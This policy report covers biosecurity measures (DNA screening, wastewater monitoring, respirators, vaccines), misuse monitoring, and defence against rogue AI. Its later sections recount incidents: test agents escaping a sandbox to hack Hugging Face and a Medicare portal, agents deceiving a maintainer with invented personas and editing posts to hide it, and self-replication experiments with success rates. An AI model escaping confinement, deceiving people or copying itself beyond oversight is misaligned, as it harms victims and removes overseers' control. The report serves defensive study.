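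Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants disclosures to stay vague enough that a bad actor can't tell which providers are lax. This is sensible, but it means the public may never see full results on how well screening works.

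The law varies a great deal:

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed law, adoption expected in 2027 | Anyone selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Providers and customers, voluntarily |
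| New Zealand | Bill, stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Would include private companies |
| China and India | No national policy | Some large Chinese providers screen voluntarily |

The American policy is the most detailed. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

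Privately funded buyers are outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that they do about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. Two bills in Congress could cover them. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could reach roughly half of global orders, because foreign firms would have to comply to sell there.

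*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. If the new policy keeps to its schedule, binding rules with verification will arrive 25 years after the poliovirus synthesis.

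Providers pay for most of the checking. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a company that skips it may win the business. This free-rider problem is real and is a good reason to make screening compulsory, although Gammack has an interest in rules that bind his competitors, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could favour large firms.

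NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners if it gets the funding. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford says NIST has a lot to do in very little time and that its funding is uncertain. Testing is particularly important because AI can design sequences that less closely resemble those in the databases. Screening against a fixed list would gradually become less effective, so the list has to be kept up to date. Of the measures here, screening is the one a stronger model is most likely to weaken.

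### Finding an outbreak early

If someone causes an outbreak anyway, doctors may be the first to notice, when several patients have an illness that the usual tests can't identify. That can take weeks, because the first patients may be scattered across hospitals and early symptoms often look like flu.

Infected people shed traces of many viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill, so testing it can detect an outbreak early. One sample from a treatment plant covers a whole district. Most programmes test for a short list of known pathogens, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. However, a new virus makes up a minute share of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal to find it.

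Routine sewage testing can give earlier warning of an outbreak, as polio showed in 2022. British scientists who were already testing London's sewage found poliovirus before anyone there was known to be paralysed, and the health service offered booster doses to all children in the city aged one to nine. In New York State, officials learned of the virus in July, after it had paralysed a young man. Stored sewage samples later showed that it had been there since at least May. Both places, however, faced a familiar virus for which a vaccine already existed.

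The value of early detection depends on how fast the outbreak is growing. If infections start from one and double every three days, there are about 3,250 after 35 days and about 16,400 after 42. Detecting the outbreak a week earlier therefore cuts the number of infections at detection by a factor of about five (2^(7/3) ≈ 5.04). If infections doubled once a week, doing so would only halve the number.

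A health agency can use the same arithmetic to decide what to buy. In a city where infections double every three days, a system that detects the outbreak at 1,000 infections does so on about day 30. One that is ten times more sensitive detects it at 100 infections, on about day 20. A laboratory can easily lose those ten days by leaving samples in a queue, so faster shipping and analysis may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit.

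Early warning reduces harm only if someone acts on it. If the government spends the extra week arguing about whether the signal is real, the outbreak will be as large when the response begins as it would have been without the warning. Governments are more likely to argue over a metagenomic result from an unknown virus than over a positive test for polio.

Wastewater monitoring is patchy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national system since 2020, and a revised EU directive requires member states to monitor sewage for threats to public health, with national laws due by July 2027. Metagenomic monitoring, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample, is still mostly done in pilot projects. Existing sites can add a test for a newly identified virus within weeks, but a metagenomic network needs sequencing machines, trained staff and a long record of what normal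 sewage contains.

Governments pay for nearly all wastewater monitoring, and its benefit is hard to see in years without an outbreak. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the annual budget of the US National Wastewater Surveillance System from about $125 million to $25 million. Poorer countries often can't afford a monitoring network at all, which also puts other countries at risk, because an outbreak that starts in an unmonitored place will be large by the time it reaches them.

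### Masks, respirators and indoor air

Many of the most dangerous respiratory diseases spread through particles that people breathe out. A tightly fitting respirator such as the American N95 filters out at least 95 percent of test particles. Ventilation dilutes particles with outside air, portable filters remove them, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate the pathogens in them. People can use these measures without knowing which pathogen is spreading, so they can start on the day someone raises the alarm.

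Laboratory figures overstate how well masks work in everyday life, because people wear them badly or take them off. The largest randomised trial of masks covered 600 Bangladeshi villages in 2020 and 2021. In about half of the villages, Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing one properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. If the effect grew in proportion to mask use, universal use would cut these infections by roughly a third. This extrapolation is crude, and most of the masks were much simpler than respirators.

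The evidence on disinfecting indoor air is older and more limited. In the early 1940s, William Wells and colleagues put ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms at schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, about 13 percent of susceptible pupils in those classrooms caught measles, compared with about 54 percent in other classrooms. Later trials found smaller effects, partly because children also infected each other outside the classroom.

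How much reduction would be enough? Suppose each case infects 2.5 others on average. The outbreak stops growing when each case infects no more than one, so transmission must fall by 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent. No single measure above is likely to achieve that, but their effects multiply. Suppose masks cut transmission by 30 percent, cleaner air by another 30 percent, and sick people staying at home by 20 percent:

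2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.98

The outbreak would just about stop growing. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the measures work independently and that everyone mixes with everyone else. A more contagious disease would require a larger reduction in transmission, such as 80 percent if each case infected five others.

Falling short of 60 percent still helps a lot. If sick people did not stay at home, each case in this example would infect about 1.2 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. But if it had been doubling every three days, it would now double only about every two weeks. After eight weeks, one initial infection would have grown to about 17 current infections instead of about 416,000. An attacker may need only one success to start an outbreak, but its size still depends on how everyone else responds, unlike the damage from a shared flaw that opens every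 utility at once.

Few rules require these measures outside hospitals and some workplaces. Building codes mostly set ventilation rates for comfort and odour control. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose standards many codes follow, published a standard for controlling infectious particles, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Stockpiles have also been inadequate. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion respirators the country would need in a severe pandemic.

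Handing out a stockpile takes days, building a respirator factory can take a year or more, and refitting a country's schools and offices would take decades at the normal rate of renovation. Employers and building owners would pay for most of the refitting, while much of the benefit would go to people whom their visitors would otherwise have infected. Governments that want cleaner air will therefore probably have to subsidise or require it. They can tell school boards that it would also reduce colds and flu every winter, which is a better argument than protection against a hypothetical attack.

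### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines can protect people for months or years without requiring them to change their behaviour, and in the COVID-19 pandemic they prevented more deaths than any other single measure. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented about 14 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but the trials and hospital records leave little doubt that the effect was very large.

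COVID-19 vaccines came too late for the pandemic's first wave. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. This was unusually fast and relied on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder, wants to reduce the time to 100 days.

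Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late without other measures. Suppose health officials detect an outbreak at 1,000 infections. If it kept doubling every three days, it would spread through the whole population well before the vaccine was ready. If masks and cleaner air had slowed it to the two-week doubling in the example above, it would reach about 163,000 infections in that time. That would be a serious epidemic, but a vaccine could still protect nearly everybody.

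A vaccine's effect on transmission depends on how many people take it. A vaccine that blocks 90 percent of transmission must reach two thirds of the population to cut transmission by 60 percent. One that blocks 50 percent can't achieve that cut alone even if everybody takes it, though it may still prevent many deaths.

Existing drugs can be put to use faster than new ones because they have already passed safety tests. The British RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and reported in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial produced results quickly because Britain could recruit patients across its whole health service under one simple plan. A country without such a network would need to build one before an outbreak.

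For rare or hypothetical diseases, governments are almost the only customers. They pay for research, buy doses they hope never to use, and can allow emergency use before full approval. The United States, for example, holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. But governments can also withdraw this support, as the US health department did in August 2025 when it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus, so the decision weakened the country's capacity to respond on a short deadline.

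According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital emergency preparations, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. International help is largely voluntary, although the Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to assist a country endangered by a violation.

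### What can be ready in four months

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), aims for societal defences that hold even when bad actors have access to dangerous capabilities. Most of the measures above come closer to that than computer hardening does. GPT-6 Astra got through Zero Energy only months after its predecessor had failed. A respirator filters particles physically, so it doesn't become less effective when a better model comes out.

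A stronger model could still make things worse by helping more people attempt an attack, or by helping a capable group produce a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs don't work against. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have already used AI to design entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria. If existing vaccines and drugs didn't work, defenders would have to rely more on measures that don't depend on recognising the pathogen, namely broad sequencing, respirators and clean air, while they developed a treatment.

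The difficulty is time. The worked timeline in which a capability spreads 120 days after training ends allows roughly this much:

| Measure | Feasible within about four months | Usually takes years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Updating the lists that existing screeners use | Passing laws, verifying suppliers, reaching small providers abroad |
| Early detection | Adding a test at existing sewage sites | Building a network that sequences everything |
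| Respirators | Distributing stock, running existing factories at full capacity | Building factories and a national stockpile |
| Indoor air | Opening windows, buying portable filters | Refitting ventilation in schools, offices and hospitals |
| Vaccines and drugs | Testing existing drugs, starting trials of new vaccines | Research on whole families of viruses, factories for the doses |

These are rough judgements, and a government might do some things faster in an emergency. If the violation goes unnoticed for the first 60 days, only half of the time in the middle column is left. A government that hasn't started on the right-hand column by then will have to respond to the outbreak with what is already in its warehouses and buildings.

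Some of these years are spent on physical work such as building factories, and others on getting a bill through a legislature or persuading a finance ministry to fund something that will look useless until it is needed. The American screening policy came out 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, although industry supported it and both parties had backed similar rules. Starting early is therefore more valuable here than in computer security, and less is wasted if the work proves unnecessary, since most of the same equipment will be needed in the next natural pandemic.

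## What monitoring for misuse can see

Many defences depend on somebody raising an alarm. A water company can disconnect an infected machine only if it knows about the infection, and a health agency will hand out respirators only once it suspects an outbreak. Monitoring for misuse, which means looking for signs that someone is using an AI model to cause harm, could give defenders an earlier warning. It might also reveal that a prohibited model exists, though recent cases suggest this is harder.

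### Where misuse leaves traces

The company that hosts a model sees the most, because every request and answer passes through its servers. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automatic safeguards and a team of investigators.

A host can miss a harmful project if each part of it looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request, such as a price enquiry or a search for suppliers, seemed ordinary on its own.

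When someone runs a model on rented chips, the provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it usually can't read the requests. A bank's chatbot and a hacking campaign may look much the same to the provider, so its records are most useful after an incident, when investigators already have an account to look up.

Targets of an attack have their own records of logins, commands and network traffic. These records exist whichever model the attacker used, but they show the attack only once it has begun.

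Finally, some attackers leave physical traces because they have to buy materials or collect a ransom. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies look for illicit nuclear purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. A team can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the earlier step of producing nuclear material, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. DNA order screening also looks for a purchase that is hard to avoid. A spy who copies files may buy almost nothing, which leaves little for this kind of monitoring to detect.

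Which of these traces outsiders can use depends on who holds the prohibited model:

| Situation | Host's records | Computing provider's records | Target's records | Purchases and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government keeps it secret | No | No, if it uses its own chips | Yes | Partly, since a state can buy through its own agencies |
| A company holds it | Yes, if the company cooperates or a court compels it | If it rents chips | Yes | Yes |
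| Someone steals it | No, if the thief runs it | If the thief rents chips | Yes | Yes |
| The developer publishes it | Only for people who use a hosted copy | If the user rents chips | Yes | Yes |

When published weights run on private hardware, only the last two columns remain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release. For open-weight models, the code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

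In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group's test launch apparently failed, and within hours it asked Claude why, so Anthropic learned of the failure from the conversation. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally had to piece together such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. They would have to do so again if the group ran a model on its own computers, where the developer could not monitor its conversations.

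Allison and Herzog expect physical evidence to become less reliable too. They subtract the detectors' ability from the violators' ability to hide, and if the result is positive, a secret programme is more likely to succeed. Their illustrative values for today are 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, which gives −30. The two abilities grow differently in the model. Commercial AI improves smoothly and quickly at first, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the 1991 discovery that inspectors had largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme.

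### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, because they inferred that it might host the answers to their test. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
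|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
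| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, when a system that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but could not tell which model the system used. The model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

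OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

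Finding the source of the intrusion took nine days from its start, which is quick for a case like this, and required records from both companies. But OpenAI had had signs of trouble for more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff who investigated on 27 June traced the activity to a hacking test. They may not have considered it urgent because such a test is meant to produce hacking.

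Outside scrutiny also depended on the developer. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June fell outside that period.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data elsewhere. It reached public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

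OpenAI discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack, when it began reviewing its models' past behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of runs. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show how long each step took:

| Step | Dates (Australian time) | Delay |
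|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff read the email | 10 to 11 September | 35 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The email therefore arrived 83 days after the breach. (Press reports that give 84 days count from the American date.) ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its part of the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts".

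The agency, Services Australia, apparently noticed nothing in those 83 days. The portal was an old system holding data that the prime minister called non-sensitive, so it may have had less protection than the agency's main systems. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. Two cases are too few to establish which outcome is more typical, but many public bodies are probably more like Services Australia than like a technology company with its own AI tools.

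If the agent had been a prohibited model run by a secret developer, nobody would have sent the email, and the breach might have gone unnoticed until somebody replaced the portal.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on hacking.

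The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying authorities and affected organisations. It published the case in November but did not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But it names no victims and publishes no technical evidence for the attribution, so readers have to trust the company, which also sells AI for cyber defence.

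Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see that 30 intrusions belonged to one campaign. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each target would have had to notice its own intrusion, and the targets would then have had to compare records to discover the connection.

In all three cases, the developer could search the records of its own model's activity. Even so, OpenAI found one victim only after another victim's public disclosure prompted a review. If someone runs a prohibited model in secret, only the violator has those records, and outsiders have to start from what happened to the victims.

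### Identifying the attacker and the model

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. After a violation, governments would also want to know which model the attacker used, because criminals' use of a prohibited model would show that it had spread. Governments need this evidence to justify sanctions or persuade others that someone broke the agreement, but victims can repair their systems without it.

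An attack's sophistication is weak evidence of who carried it out or whether a prohibited model exists. Anthropic reports that sophistication used to be a clue to who was responsible, but that individual operators can now run campaigns that recently required teams with specialist skills. An unusually skilful attack wouldn't prove that a prohibited model exists, because developers have lawful models that the public has never seen. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Investigators comparing the attack with the abilities of released models could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a prohibited model was behind it.

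More reliable evidence comes from the details around an attack, such as server names, storage accounts, payments, seized computers and informants. Evidence of this kind connected OpenAI to Hugging Face. An agency would probably need luck, or a source inside the violator's organisation, to link an attack to a particular set of weights.

Even a host with full access to conversations sometimes can't identify the user. Anthropic says it could not attribute the work of one China-based user, who was designing an anti-torpedo system, to a specific organisation. Misuse monitoring is therefore more likely to help limit damage than to prove a violation. Governments would still have to prove that from inspections and intelligence.

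### What incident sharing adds

Hosts can see only the use of their own models, as Anthropic notes about the espionage campaign. Anthropic also describes a platform that used models from more than one company to serve virologists, some of them connected to military institutions. It banned the accounts in May 2026 and passed its findings to other AI companies and governments. This gave the other companies a chance to act on their part of the activity, but the operator was back within days.

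Victims can also share information about attacks without the violator's cooperation. If a company publishes the server addresses an intruder used, others can search their own records for them. Thirty organisations that pooled such information might recognise a single campaign without help from any AI company, which makes sharing between victims particularly valuable when the attacker runs the model privately.

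In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the breach by email to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The address was also prone to hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard of the breach five days after the email, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard after nine. A staffed contact point for AI incidents could have saved most of those nine days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

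On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. The company intends to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect third parties go on a slower track, with only an initial notice "as soon as possible". Announcing a flaw before the victim fixes it could help other attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication, but the company can still tell the victim privately at once.

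Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Australia's government began considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and a company that expects an investigation may want to consult its lawyers before contacting anyone. Legal protection for prompt reports would reduce this problem, though it might also let a careless developer avoid serious penalties.

### False alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a company hosts a model for 10 million users, of whom 10 are planning a serious attack. In one month, its detector flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else:

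True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack. If an investigator needs an hour to review each flagged user, the company needs about 60 people working full time. Catching all 10 planners instead of nine would add one true alarm and barely change the workload, so reducing false alarms matters far more.

Independent evidence can greatly reduce false alarms. If investigators could also check the flagged users for suspicious purchases, and this check were just as accurate, about eight planners and ten innocent people would remain, so almost half of the remaining suspects would be planners. When people run a model on private hardware, investigators lose the first check. Applying the purchase check alone to the same 10 million people would again produce about 10,000 false alarms.

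Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity from users linked to institutions of hostile states, a much smaller group than all its users, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't claim that the biologists in its published cases meant any harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them in danger.

False alarms can also get in the way of defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

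Too many false alarms also make people slower to believe a true one. Staff who regularly receive hoaxes have less reason to open every message immediately, and a security team used to strange behaviour in hacking tests may let another test continue despite it.

### The cost to privacy

To look for misuse, a host has to analyse conversations and keep some of them for later investigation. People tell AI models about their illnesses, legal troubles and business plans, so these records are sensitive even if no employee reads them. Thieves could steal them, and a government could demand them to find its critics.

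Companies can limit how much of their users' conversations staff read. Anthropic uses software to summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can start by looking for patterns of misuse in the summaries, but the software still has to process everyone's conversations. Anthropic also argues that it can offer its most advanced biology skills safely only if it verifies users and their institutions and retains some data. This may be reasonable for a few thousand professional biologists, but it would be much harder to justify for everyone who asks about a virus.

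After a violation, closer monitoring of hosted services would mostly affect people using lawful models and would miss anyone running the prohibited model on private hardware. To find them, a government would have to look into private computers, the kind of invasive control that Toner objects to.

Monitoring by potential targets of an attack is usually less intrusive, because a hospital or power company mainly watches its own systems and staff. The effect of purchase monitoring on privacy depends on how broad the monitoring is. Sellers can check orders for a short list of dangerous goods without learning much about other customers, but searching bank records for signs of a planned attack would cover almost the whole population and produce a correspondingly large number of false alarms.

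## Harms that societal defence does not reach

Most of the measures so far assume that a person uses the prohibited model to attack somebody. Many supporters of strict training limits fear other harms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists four dangers: misuse, loss of control, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a harmful regime becomes too stable for anyone to remove. Account bans and DNA screening mainly address misuse, and may do little about a model that acts on its own or a government that uses one in secret. Some countries also can't afford the defences that do work.

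### What models have done on their own

To stay out of its operators' control, a model would have to copy its weights to other computers, find chips to run them on, and keep the copies running after people noticed. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks, such as passing the identity checks of a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent. They did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI simplified the tasks and thinks the models would probably fail in the real world. AISI had not yet seen evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to Transformer's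 *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Studies from this period disagree about whether AI systems can copy themselves. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could already do so from start to finish. But Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, who reviewed 19 studies of models up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for self-replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it conflicted. They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence, not the probability. None of the 19 studies closely matched real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic study of the most dangerous abilities, since a realistic test of escape would give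 the model a real chance to escape.

In May 2026, the security lab Palisade Research tested the copying step that earlier models had struggled with. Its agents had to find a flaw in a web application, steal login details and set up a working copy of a model on the machine they had broken into. Palisade reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in 33 percent each. The best result a year earlier was 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In one run, a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each country.

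This was still an easy test. The researchers told the agents to copy themselves, chose the target machines and planted the weaknesses. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacking expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought moving 100 GB for every new machine would attract attention. That is a good point about monitored networks, but over a one-gigabit-per-second connection the transfer takes only about 13 minutes, so somebody would have to react very quickly to interrupt it.

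In July 2026, models acted outside their instructions on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

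AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to believe that they had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people. AISI can't yet tell how well the agents understood that the people were real.

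Such behaviour isn't confined to one laboratory. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, partly over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. California says the company has provided little other information, so outsiders can't judge how serious most of these cases were. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further allegation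 that some agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Sourbut (2026) reports in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and have broken out of their own test environments. A full escape, in which a model would keep running beyond its developer's reach, was still hypothetical when he wrote in October.

### What defence can do about a rogue model

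AISI's July incident is the closest thing to a real test of ordinary defences against a misbehaving model, and they worked. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's own security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. However, AISI admits that several cases were close and depended on people being alert. The test was also limited because the agents were trying to solve an exercise rather than to survive.

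Defenders could also deny a rogue model computing power. Identity checks at cloud providers are a doubtful way to do this, because models in AISI's tests were best at getting money and computing power. The model's size is a better obstacle. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1,000 GB, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so each copy would need at least 13 of these chips. Very few hacked computers would be of any use to it. But MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared, so a copy could run on one that inspectors don't know about. A smaller model could hide on far more computers, since Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip.

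If copies have already spread, defenders have to shut them down faster than new ones appear. Palisade's public simulator has Opus making 13,000 copies in 12 hours, on the assumption that weak machines never run out. A simple growth formula shows what this would demand of defenders:

N(t) = e^((b − d)t)

Here N is the number of copies after t hours, starting from one. Each copy makes new ones at rate b, and defenders remove copies at rate d. Without any removal, 13,000 copies in 12 hours implies that b is about 0.79 per hour, or a doubling every 53 minutes. N falls only if d is larger than b, so defenders have to shut down the average copy within about 76 minutes. If hardening halved b, there would be about 114 copies after 12 hours without removal, and defenders would have about two and a half hours to shut down the average copy.

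Palisade's researchers call their simulation an upper limit, and a shortage of suitable chips would greatly slow the spread. Even so, the calculation shows that defenders are more likely to fail at noticing copies than at removing them. AISI stopped its agents an hour after the alarm went off, but their unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

Removing copies in many countries is also hard for police. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, malicious software that had infected more than a million computers, and they later used the servers to delete it from victims' machines. Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November. Emotet relied on central servers that police could seize, but copies of a model that can each act alone might not need such servers.

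Governments can make sure that essential services are able to run without the systems under attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. In 2019, the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro ran plants manually during a ransomware attack and recovered its files from backups. Both responses depended on equipment that people could still operate by hand and on staff who knew how. The ability to work manually will matter more as hospitals and power companies give more work to AI, because the surest way to stop a rogue model may be to disconnect data centres that also run lawful AI services.

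### Whether a far more capable model would defeat all this

Yudkowsky and Soares think none of these measures would work against a superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity has essentially already lost". They also argue that such an AI wouldn't make clumsy mistakes. If so, the agents that AISI and Hugging Face caught are weak evidence that the same defences would catch a much more capable one. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology even against human attackers, because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

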